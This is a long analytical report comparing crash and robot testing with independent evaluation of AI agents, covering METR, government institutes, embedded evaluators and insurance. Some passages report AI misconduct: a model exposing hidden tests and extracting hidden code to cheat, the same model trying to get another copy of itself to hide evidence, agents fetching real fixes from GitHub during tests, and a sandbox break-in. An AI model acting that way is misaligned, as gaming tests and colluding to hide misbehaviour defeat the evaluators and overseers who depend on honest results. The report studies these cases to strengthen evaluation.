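| Test | Who runs the trials | Sources of money include | Link to a tested system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real Robot Challenge 2022 | Max Planck Institute | DeepMind, for the prizes | No prize-winner came from DeepMind |
| Dallas bench | Any laboratory that builds one | US science agency, NVIDIA, XPeng | NVIDIA makes GR00T |
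| RoboArena | Seven universities | US, Canadian and Korean public bodies, Amazon, Toyota's research institute | Three authors helped create the top policy |
| RoboColosseum | Hired operators | Singapore's robotics programme | Five authors helped create MolmoAct2 |

The strongest policy in RoboArena was π0-FAST-DROID. Karl Pertsch, Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine co-wrote the RoboArena paper and also helped develop π0 and the FAST method that this policy uses. Finn and Levine co-founded Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0. Random assignment and hidden policy names would have made it hard for them to bias individual verdicts. All seven policies started from one of two base models, so RoboArena was hardly a comparison of rival companies' systems.

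RoboColosseum has a more awkward link to MolmoAct2, one of the robot policies it compares. Its corresponding author, Jiafei Duan, and four of his colleagues worked on both. A reader would notice this only by comparing the two author lists. The YAM robot's set-up copies the one used for MolmoAct2, and all the policies in the blind comparisons on the YAM and the SO-101 had trained on MolmoAct2's datasets. In those comparisons, MolmoAct2 had the best estimated score of the five policies in all six task categories. After all five learned from new demonstrations, it came second or third on every robot.

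A familiar set-up would produce that pattern, but so might other differences between the two parts of the project, such as the tasks. There is no sign that anyone favoured MolmoAct2 on purpose, and the operators didn't know which policy they were watching. But blinding the operators doesn't remove any advantage that came from the choice of cameras and training data, so a rival company would be right to want a say in both before entering.

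A developer should also ask who will train its policy. For the tests with 100 demonstrations, RoboColosseum's team trained all five policies by adapting each developer's published method. In an early attempt with NVIDIA's GR00T, the policy learned to give the same output regardless of its input. The team noticed and fixed the problem, but a subtler mistake might have gone unnoticed and lowered NVIDIA's ranking by several places. Developers should therefore be able to check the training of their own policy before the scored runs begin.

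### Test sites for hire

A public test site can stay open for years, while research projects tend to end when their grants do. Fukushima prefecture built the Fukushima Robot Test Field, where robot makers can try out their robots in a mock industrial plant, a tunnel and damaged buildings. The European Union's Testing and Experimentation Facilities, which started in 2023, let companies try their AI and robots in realistic conditions for manufacturing, health care, farming and cities. The European Commission and national governments share the cost.

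These sites give makers somewhere to test their robots, but they don't by themselves produce comparisons. A maker can hire a tunnel, find out that its robot gets stuck and keep the result private. Buyers learn which robot is better only if several makers run the same test and agree to publish the results. NIST's humanoid proposal at least supplies a common set of tasks that such sites could use.

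Who owns the tester also matters. The Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center makes Tiangong Ultra, so it would not be a third party if it tested a competitor's robot, however carefully it ran the trials.

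## Who tests AI agents today, and on whose terms?

Government institutes, nonprofits and companies all test AI agents, and all of them depend on developers for anything beyond an ordinary customer's access.

UK AISI is part of the British technology ministry. Its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department and was formerly called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Taxpayers fund both, and both have tested unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers.

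METR and Transluce are American nonprofits that study what AI models can do and how they behave. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its assessments, although OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free tokens. METR lists 15 reports on particular models since 2023. It still needs developers' cooperation, and it wrote twelve of the reports in partnership with them. The other three cover Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen, that anyone could download.

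The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new package that combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an accountant's examination of how a firm protects its customers' data. The assessors retest the agent every quarter. But firms that want such a certificate normally choose and pay the commercial assessor themselves, as issuers did with credit ratings.

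### METR tests GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI let METR use the final model remotely and also provided a "railfree" version, the model's unedited written reasoning, a guide to setting up its coding software, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. The report doesn't state how long the testers had.

METR measures agents by their "time horizon". It gives an agent software tasks of different lengths, judged by how long a human expert would need, and estimates the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was very hard to estimate because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it put code in its interim submissions that exposed the hidden tests its work had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected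 answer.

The estimate depends on what METR does with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The lowest estimate is about a day and a half of work, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

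METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors and could not fully automate AI research. It based this partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. It also judged that the model fell short of the "Critical" level of self-improvement, as defined by OpenAI. METR was open about relying on OpenAI's scores and definition.

The evaluation covered the model's conduct only briefly. METR saw the model cheat, and OpenAI's incident records included cases where it tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents, because that suggests the company would also catch worse ones. This argument works only while models misbehave clumsily enough to be caught. METR acknowledges that a later model with a cleaner record might have learned to avoid detection,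 and that a test before release cannot rule this out.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. The two sides informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. A robot maker has no such power over a NIST score sheet. METR told readers not to treat its evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

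### METR studies Anthropic

METR has begun to examine companies as well as individual models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several developers gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public details could appear in the public report.

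METR then ran a longer study of Anthropic between August and October to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. Over 11 weeks, METR's staff reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing records, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 times the previous pace, which would be little change, to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the tests. It falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes models from other companies.

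Outsiders can't check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other AI developers move faster, which is believable, since a rival would want to know what speeds up Anthropic's research.

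However, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether the missing evidence affected the findings. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It could also state its main conclusions about risk freely. These terms were better than OpenAI's in June, when METR had no such guarantee.

Some of METR's conclusions about Anthropic were unwelcome. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it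 plausible that the company had already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

Anthropic gave METR more access after the critical review in May, so in this case at least, a negative report did not lead Anthropic to drop the evaluator.

### The turn to embedded evaluators

Support for embedding evaluators in AI companies, with access close to an employee's, grew quickly after the Hugging Face break-in. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding evaluators. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at his company.

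Apollo Research wants evaluators present before a model is finished. It also says that much of the risk depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether it monitors every copy of a model and what staff do after an alarm.

On 18 September more than 100 people signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It has five conditions:

1. Evaluators must be independent. AI companies may not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. Evaluators keep editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.
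2. Each company should take in several evaluation organisations with different expertise and let them disagree in public.
3. Evaluators can publish their findings, methods and terms. The company may redact only for limited reasons and within a limited time, and evaluators can speak directly to its board.
4. The company may not retaliate over an unflattering report, and the evaluators' funding must survive one.
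5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the heads of several organisations that evaluate AI. Some of them could get work from this, but the first condition would cost evaluators money by barring them from selling other services to the companies they assess.

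### The first contracts

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, on the day the letter appeared. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards, according to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. That is an average of at least $200 million a year each, at least four times what Koivula and Tlaie's voluntary fund would collect from its largest contributor.

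Accenture is an awkward choice under the Forum's first condition. It earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, and in December 2025 it announced a joint business group with Anthropic to bring Claude to its clients. A report that put customers off Claude could hurt Accenture too. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is cleaner. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the firm they evaluate or depend on it financially. Six METR researchers now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic can't veto publication and can demand redactions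 only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR's November report on Anthropic's research was still subject to the company's older, broader redaction right.

METR's researchers are inside Anthropic at the company's invitation. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But those examiners work for the government, and a bank can't ask them to leave.

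OpenAI published its own expectations in September. They comprise four areas for outside assessors to test and seven principles, including time for the company to fix problems before publication, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. In November it named four embedded assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of AI models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out some of the terms, which are tighter than METR's at Anthropic:

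| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Limits on publication | Redactions in narrow categories | Redactions of confidential information; extra rules for what staff say | Redactions of non-public information; nothing on internal-only models |

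Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on any requests for more access, though Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refuses. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers the computing and equipment.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious limit on Transluce. It will study at least one such model, and Apollo argues for embedding on the grounds that some of the worst risks arise before release. Transluce will send its full, unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, a board committee that also hears disputes. How much this helps depends on whether the committee is willing to act against the company's management.

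Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This rule keeps gossip and misunderstandings out of the report. It also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of something true and embarrassing, although Apollo can then tell readers that OpenAI declined and explain how that limited its conclusions.

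Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She says employees "help you find your blind spots". An assessor with a list of approved documents can check the claims it already knows about but will struggle to discover a problem that nobody mentioned.

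Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. Korbak has a grievance against OpenAI, which had fired him and two other safety employees that autumn, but the published terms support him on access. OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce expects broader access in a further assessment in early 2027, but the details are not settled.

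Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to fix problems during training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it is closer to consultancy than to third-party testing.

### AEF-1 and its critic

The AI Evaluator Forum also publishes AEF-1, a standard for the conditions under which evaluators work. Under it, a developer must not have organisational or financial control over its evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest and fill in a checklist about them. METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, were among the first to use the standard, and Transluce will use it to document the terms of its work at OpenAI.

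The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the standard has many flaws. After he published an essay on 28 November about the Forum's ties to the AI industry, people involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1. He read it and published a second critique five days later, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026).

#### Old jobs and new ones

AEF-1's checklist has a question about whether any staff on an evaluation "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or who is about to join it, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

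Bak-Coleman gives examples of ties between evaluators and the AI companies whose work they assess. One METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic during the study of Anthropic's research, but METR's checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation of one of OpenAI's models.

METR itself disclosed the talks about jobs, which was more than the checklist required. AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts arguably covers such talks, but a checklist is most useful when evaluators don't have to decide which of their own conflicts matter. Adding a question about the past four years and another about job offers would close most of this gap. Disclosure wouldn't exclude anyone, which matters because few people have the skills and many of them have worked for AI companies. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded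 assessors already include a section on "cool off periods".

#### Rivals with a stake

The ban on financial control applies only to the developer under evaluation. Under that clause alone, Anthropic could control an evaluator that tests OpenAI, as long as the evaluator disclosed any equity stake. Rival developers have good reason to worry about this.

Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and it is now an assessor at OpenAI. He doesn't claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and Anthropic may no longer hold the stake. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. A rival that invested in the assessor might welcome a harsh report on OpenAI, while a founder hoping to sell the assessor to OpenAI might prefer a favorable one.

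American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a company whose product competes with the one being considered can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. AI evaluators could similarly keep anyone with such a tie away from the final conclusions.

#### Wanting to be invited back

In Bak-Coleman's hypothetical example, an evaluator gives a company a favourable report partly because he fears it won't invite him back. Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 can't address this problem, and he is probably right, because a checklist can record who pays an evaluator but not whether the evaluator is hoping for future work.

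The Forum's letter prohibits retaliation, but a company that drops a critical evaluator can always say it wanted a fresh view. The letter's second condition, which encourages companies to use several evaluators, would make that excuse more believable. METR's experience after its critical review of Anthropic is evidence against this concern, but it is a single case and Anthropic could have chosen otherwise. The problem would be smaller if someone other than the developer assigned the evaluator, as in the pooled funds that Kalkar and colleagues propose.

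Bak-Coleman also objects to the standard's treatment of evaluators' families and colleagues, and of donors with undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The objection about donors matters most for nonprofits, because an evaluator that refuses a developer's money may still depend on a donor who owns shares in that developer. The Forum has had only days to respond.

### Government testers and the White House

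A government institute doesn't need donations or developers' fees, but it has political superiors. According to *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, CAISSI officials, who work in an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

The report doesn't establish that anyone changed a test result. But the White House also negotiates with the companies CAISI tests and would like its AI policy to look successful, so a developer it favours might get a gentler assessment, and one out of favour might fear a harsher one. An informal reporting line makes either harder to detect because it may leave no record of instructions.

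Governments also take sides between countries. In 2025 the centre, then still CAISI, published a comparison that found DeepSeek's models behind American ones in performance, cost and security. The finding may have been correct, but DeepSeek would be unlikely to see a department that promotes American business as neutral.

Secret rules make the problem worse. Newsday (2026) reported that President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that lets the government vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release if the developer agrees. Officials completed the detailed framework by 1 August. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the White House called them to a briefing. In September a group of advocates wrote to the president asking him to publish the framework (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). An AI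 company that can't read the framework has to trust the officials who wrote it, whereas robot makers can read NIST's tests in advance.

Congress could give the centre a stronger legal basis. A discussion draft from June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, has a section on the centre under its old name. Officials could cite a legal mandate when refusing an improper request, though it wouldn't stop political pressure.

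### What the law requires

Most of the current American rules leave the decision to the developer:

| Rule | What it provides | Must developers take part? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Outside auditors or evaluators | No |
| Federal review before release | Up to a month of government vetting | No |
| California's SB 813 | Designated IVOs | No |
| Connecticut's pilot | Verification that a company can cite in a civil case | No |
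| Illinois's SB 315 | Yearly audits of large AI developers from 2028 | Yes |

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord of 29 September 2026. Microsoft did not, though its chief executive had publicly backed embedded evaluators. In December the six agreed on deadlines, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

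Oddly, each company must hire its auditor a month before its own standards are due. The auditor could use that month to comment on the draft standards, but it would then be auditing standards it had helped to write.

Desai identifies a larger gap in the accord, which doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep its promise by letting METR read its internal records or by hiring a firm for a narrow review of paperwork. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited assessments, so she would benefit from stricter qualifications, but she is right about the gap. OpenAI already counts its embedded pilot towards its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible even though the pilot falls short of what Altman promised.

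The state measures are more specific about who does the testing. California's designated independent verification organizations (IVOs) could help buyers tell qualified evaluators from unqualified ones, though developers don't have to use them. Illinois requires auditors to be financially independent.

Lawmakers can set a date for audits more easily than they can make the methods ready. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want remains "notoriously difficult". METR's three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol are an example. An Illinois auditor in 2028 will need a rule for handling cheating, and developers will strongly prefer some rules over others.

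The European Union's AI Act requires developers to evaluate the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks, but doesn't require them to use an outside evaluator. Companies that sign the accompanying voluntary code of practice agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators. They can skip this if the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if they look for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

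The Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, which gives it an alternative when it doubts the tester a developer chose. But the Commission may have trouble finding experts whom developers haven't already hired or hosted. METR, which already gives the Commission's AI Office technical help, also works with the companies.

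## Which lessons from robots and cars hold for AI agents?

The most direct proposal for copying crash tests appeared on the online forum LessWrong in May 2026. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* argues that independent testers should take over the benchmarks that AI companies advertise, with Euro NCAP as the model. Its author also wrote the post in which OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bug reports.

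Companies often changed how they ran the test. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks and gave it a planning tool. For Claude 4, it used all 500, removed the planning tool and turned off the model's reasoning. It turned reasoning on for Opus 4.6 and averaged the results of 25 attempts, then averaged only 5 for Opus 4.7. OpenAI used 477 tasks and averaged 4 attempts, and Google averaged 10 for Gemini 3.

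Leaving out 23 tasks can bias a score, while averaging 5 attempts instead of 25 only makes it less precise. An agent that solves 80% of OpenAI's 477 tasks could score from 76% to 81% on the full 500. Companies' own figures are more reliable on simpler tests. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions, match independent runs.

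Under the LessWrong proposal, a company would give the tester access to a new model at least a week before release. The tester would run the benchmarks by a standard method and publish the scores on release day. Companies, governments and donors would share the cost, but no funder would contribute so much that the tester would fail without it, and no company would sit on the board. The author admits that companies have little reason to join, but thinks one volunteer could make the others' refusal conspicuous, which is the unravelling argument again. Carmakers also attacked Euro NCAP at first and said no car could earn its top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later.

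### Objections to the proposal

Euro NCAP doesn't let carmakers choose which crash tests their cars undergo. Under this proposal, an AI company would tell the tester which benchmarks to run, so it could leave out the ones where its agent scores worst. Marking omitted benchmarks "ABSTAINED", as NIST does for robots, would help.

A week is also very short. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reports that even light automated testing takes one to two weeks, including checking and writing up the results.

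*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, makes a broader attack. It argues that AI companies decide who gets access, when and under what secrecy terms, so evaluators can't risk offending them. It also argues that testing puts the burden on outsiders to prove that a model is dangerous, when the company should have to prove that it is safe. Readers replied that some AI laws already exist, and that having working evaluators makes stricter laws easier to pass and enforce.

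The objection about access is the more serious one for a crash-test scheme, since Euro NCAP gets much of its strength from being able to buy the cars it tests. The burden of proof matters less because star ratings have changed how companies build cars without ever deciding whether a car may go on sale.

### Six conditions

Crash tests and robot tests became useful under conditions that agents meet only in part:

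| Condition | Cars | Response robots | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tester has the product that customers get | Yes, with checks on cars from the maker | Mostly; buyers can repeat the tests on delivery | Only with the same model version, software and settings |
| The product stays the same long enough | Mostly, apart from software updates | Yes, unless someone changes the configuration | Often not |
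| The score predicts results in real use | Yes for the older crash tests | Plausibly, but nobody has compared scores with field results | Unproven |
| Someone acts on the score | Fleet buyers, car buyers, insurers | Agencies buying robots | A few insurers and buyers |
| The tester can get the product without the maker's consent | Yes, once it is on sale | In principle, though NIST relied on makers to bring robots and operators | Usually for released models, no for unreleased ones |
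| Testing is safe away from the maker's premises | Yes | Yes | Mostly for released models, doubtful for the strongest unreleased ones |

### What counts as the product?

A car arrives at the test laboratory complete, but an AI agent consists of a model and a scaffold (some researchers call it a "harness"), which may come from different companies.

The wrong scaffold can ruin a score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 68% with a scaffold made for software engineering and 34% with a general-purpose one. Poor installation can do even more damage. One scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, according to research cited by Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*

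Scaffolds that customers use seem to differ much less. Liu and Han ran seven models through three of them (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode), then repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard tasks, swapping the scaffold typically changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, and rerunning the same scaffold changed just as many. On a larger set of 445 tasks, eight of the twelve differences between scaffolds were within 5 points.

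In one exception, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with a Qwen model, apparently because it didn't continue answers that the length limit had cut off. In another, it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with a DeepSeek model on the hard tasks. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that across benchmarks the choice of model moved scores 5.2 times as much as the choice of scaffold.

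So one shared scaffold is probably enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but it could reverse the order of two close rivals. How much the choice of scaffold matters also depends on the test. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), model rankings were similar across scaffolds on a benchmark about reproducing research but very different on one about browsing the web.

Someone also has to pick the shared scaffold. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) sensibly recommends fixing it before a comparison starts, and gives OpenAI's own Codex as an example. Codex is open source, but rivals might still object to using it. The LessWrong proposal handles this well. A company that wants to use its own scaffold gets two published scores, one with that scaffold and one with the standard one.

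The token limit is also part of the product being tested. In a UK AISI hacking exercise that OpenAI cites, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and they were still rising. A test that stops at 10 million may greatly understate what a rich customer or a determined criminal could get the agent to do.

### How long does a result last?

Euro NCAP's ratings expire after six years, but an AI model can change several times in one year. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) report in *Silent Updates* that DeepSeek ran ten successive releases under the same name, "deepseek-chat", over nineteen months, about one every two months. A thorough evaluation could be out of date by the time the evaluator published it.

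Customers can often avoid this by asking for a fixed version, identified by date or number, which all nine AI companies in the study offer. But none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests is the one described in its safety report. Even if the model stays the same, the company can change the filters or standing instructions around it.

Unannounced changes to online models are fairly common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 online model services for more than four months, which found 37 suspected changes at 29 of the services. All but three affected open-weight models. A hosting company can alter the copy of such a model that it runs for customers, who might have expected open-weight models to be the most stable.

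Scaffolds change even faster. Liu and Han cite research that found popular scaffolds had more than two releases a day. In another study they cite, 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold brought no significant gain in score, so most updates probably don't need a new evaluation, but it is hard to know which ones do.

Constant monitoring can help, and one hourly method costs about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives. That method needs word probabilities, which many companies hide, but *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents one that works from ordinary answers. A detected change could trigger a short retest, followed by a full one if the scores had moved.

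The hosting company Replicate goes further by labeling each version with a code computed from its files and keeping old versions available. An evaluator who records the code can later check that customers are getting exactly the same files. Abraham and Bucknall found no other company that offers this, but Replicate shows that it is possible.

### What do insurers want from a test?

IIHS could compare its ratings with years of data on crashes and deaths. Nobody seems to have made a similar comparison for AI agents. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified because higher scores no longer reflected better software work and increasingly reflected how much of the test a model had seen in training, according to its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*.

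Insurers have a financial reason to want better evidence. Joerg Proeve, a consultant to insurers, writes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* that most currently look at governance, such as who approves a new system and whether a person oversees it. When a technology firm buys a standard policy with an AI endorsement, no one tests the model, and the price depends on factors such as revenue, headcount and past claims.

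A few insurers do use tests. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered a performance warranty that pays out if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla draws on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) puts an agent through thousands of simulated attacks, certifies it and then arranges the insurance.

The law firm Fenwick says some other insurers are narrowing their cover for AI at 2026 renewals through new exclusions and the questions on application forms.

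Answers on a form are weak evidence. According to Proeve, cyber insurers used to ask whether a company had multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity. Applicants ticked yes, but half the time they hadn't set it up properly. Insurers began checking for themselves only after a wave of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021.

Rune Kvist of AIUC drew the comparison with cars in Fortune (2025): "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies." IIHS does accept some tests that carmakers run, but the general point is fair. Proeve objects that an insurer's evaluation of its own customer isn't independent. An insurer that passes a dangerous agent may have to pay for the damage, so it has a better reason to be strict than a credit rating agency had. But it also wants to sell the policy, and a rival insurer or a customer can't easily check its work. IIHS avoids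 much of this problem because so many insurers fund it together.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, want insurers to form a similar body for AI. Insurers would use evaluation scores in place of missing loss data when setting prices, and adjust for the agent's safeguards and the industry it works in. Trout and colleagues also want a shared database of incidents. Trout works for AIUC, which would benefit from these proposals.

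The database should probably come first. Until someone can match scores with losses, an insurer can use scores to judge which agent looks safer, but not to decide how much less to charge for covering it. Proeve says he has seen no public demonstration of a link between scores and losses. He quotes the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which says current evaluation methods "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose".

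Even good tests of individual agents would not address one of the insurers' larger worries, which is that many agents could fail for the same reason. Trout and colleagues say three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. If one of those models had a serious fault, thousands of customers could make claims at once, including customers whose agents had all passed their tests.

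### Can the tester get the model?

Anyone with an account can test a released model, much as IIHS can buy a car from a dealer, but the company can close the account. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine companies have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly do so. Cohere bans it outright. The other five forbid certain competing uses, which should affect a rival's research team more than a non-profit. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under such a clause, and the press reported that benchmarking was among the reasons.

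Some models never become generally available. Anthropic released Mythos only to selected users in April 2026 because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Ed Pocock of Gallagher Re points out that limited release keeps the most capable models away from the people insurers rely on to evaluate them. UK AISI was still able to test Mythos, and published an evaluation of its hacking abilities that same month.

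Outsiders can test restricted and unreleased models, but only with the developer's consent. The model normally stays on the developer's computers, while the tester's sandbox holds the files and tools.

The sandbox also has to keep the agent in. In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents could use the web, and in 71% of trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models they downloaded the real fix from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The researchers discarded those runs and blocked every connection except the one to the model. That was enough for software repair tests, but it might not contain a model with the hacking skills to get out, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

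A sandbox leak at a shared test site could put rival companies' systems at risk. For the strongest unreleased models, it makes more sense for evaluators to work at the developer's own site, as Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to allow. These evaluators lack the freedom of testers who buy the product, so their contract with the developer has to protect them.

### Testing the service where it works

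Crash tests can ignore who owns a car because a crash affects it in much the same way whoever the owner is. An AI agent's risks depend far more on what it is used for. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of one model that screens job applicants for one customer and drafts emails for another. Perhaps only the first use needs an outside evaluation.

Testers would evaluate a particular service and record its version, users, data, tools and human oversight. Their findings wouldn't apply to another workplace or to the model in general.

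*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) provides some evidence for this approach. It tested four models on 156 cases about banks' conduct rules, using five different set-ups. One model made mistakes in 10 cases when a reviewer checked its work and in 28 when it had to search for the bank's policy. It ranked first of the four in one of these set-ups and last in the other. The margins of error overlap between neighbouring models, so the exact ranks mean little, but the difference in mistakes would matter to a bank choosing between these set-ups.

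Leaving testing to the companies that use AI models would require many more tests, because these companies vastly outnumber the handful of leading developers. They also rarely have the inside information that a thorough evaluation needs. And if every bank designed its own test, buyers would again be unable to compare the results.

NIST's robot tests suggest a compromise in which the methods are standard but each buyer picks the ones that match its work. A bank could pick standard tests for handling complaints, protecting customer data and refusing improper payments, run them on its own set-up, and leave general tests of the model to a central body. El Filali and Bedar note that regulators require evaluation without saying what it should include, so an industry has room to agree on a list of standard tests.

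### How big would a shared sandbox have to be?

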